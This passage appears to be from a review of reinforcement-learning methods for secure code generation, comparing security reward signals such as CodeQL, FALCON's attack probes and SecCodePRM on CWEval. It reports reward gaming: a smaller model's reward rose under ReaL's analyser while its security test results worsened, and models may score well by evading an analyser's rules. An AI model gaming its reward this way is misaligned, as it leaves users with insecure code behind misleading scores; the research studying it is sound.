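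CodeQL's rating rose by 5.0 points and the result on CWEval's tests rose by 6.7, so even an analyser that misses most vulnerabilities can give useful feedback. FALCON's rating rose by 33.3 points, and the share passing CWEval's tests rose from 61.3% to 86.6%, with no overall loss of function.

FALCON has an advantage in both comparisons because its probes, like the tests that grade the results, run the code with hostile inputs. Its developers also carried out the comparisons. None of the six training settings used unit tests alone, so the results do not show how much each security score added beyond functional training alone.

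### Static analysers as judges

Many studies of secure code also use static analysers for their final evaluation. In *Position*, a short review of pitfalls in this research, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes the results look better than they are. One problem is that an analyser does not check whether the code works. SVEN, an earlier method for steering models towards secure code, had a security rate of 71.9%, but only 29.1% of its programs were both secure and working.

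Analysers can also give different results for the same code. In one example, a program written with SVEN turned data from a web request into Python objects without checking where the data came from, which lets an attacker run arbitrary code. CodeQL reported no vulnerability, while Bandit and GPT-4o flagged one. Tessa and colleagues attribute the miss to CodeQL failing to track the attacker's data through an error-handling block.

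The review presents several of its broader claims as hypotheses, including that models may score well by avoiding an analyser's rules, and one example cannot show how common such misses are. It also describes analysers as matching surface patterns, which understates what tools like CodeQL and ReaL's analyser can do, since they follow data through a program. But FALCON's experiments support the review's main concern. CodeQL missed two thirds of the insecure cases on CWEval. When ReaL's analyser provided the security score, the smaller model's reward rose while its results on security tests got worse.

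### Combining several security scores

One response is to combine checks that miss different things and to measure the result with security tests not used in training. This worked fairly well in the FALCON experiment, where adding ReaL's analyser raised the share of working and secure programs by 8.0 points for the smaller model and 2.2 for the larger one. Adding SecCodePRM raised it by 2.7 and 8.6 points, respectively.

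However, combining ReaL's analyser with SecCodePRM was no better than using the analyser alone. Both analyse code without running it, so they may miss some of the same vulnerabilities. FALCON, by contrast, can penalise a program that passes the other check but fails under attack. Le and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but they did not measure how much the checks' errors overlap.

It is also unclear which check works best with FALCON, because ReaL's analyser helped the smaller model more and SecCodePRM helped the larger one more. With 164 test tasks, a two-point difference is only three or four programs.

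Even with the best combination, about 23% of the larger model's programs were broken or insecure according to the held-out tests, which cover only some possible attacks. The policy faced the same probes throughout training, so it may have learned to withstand only those attacks. Le and colleagues suggest writing new probes as the policy changes but have not tested this.
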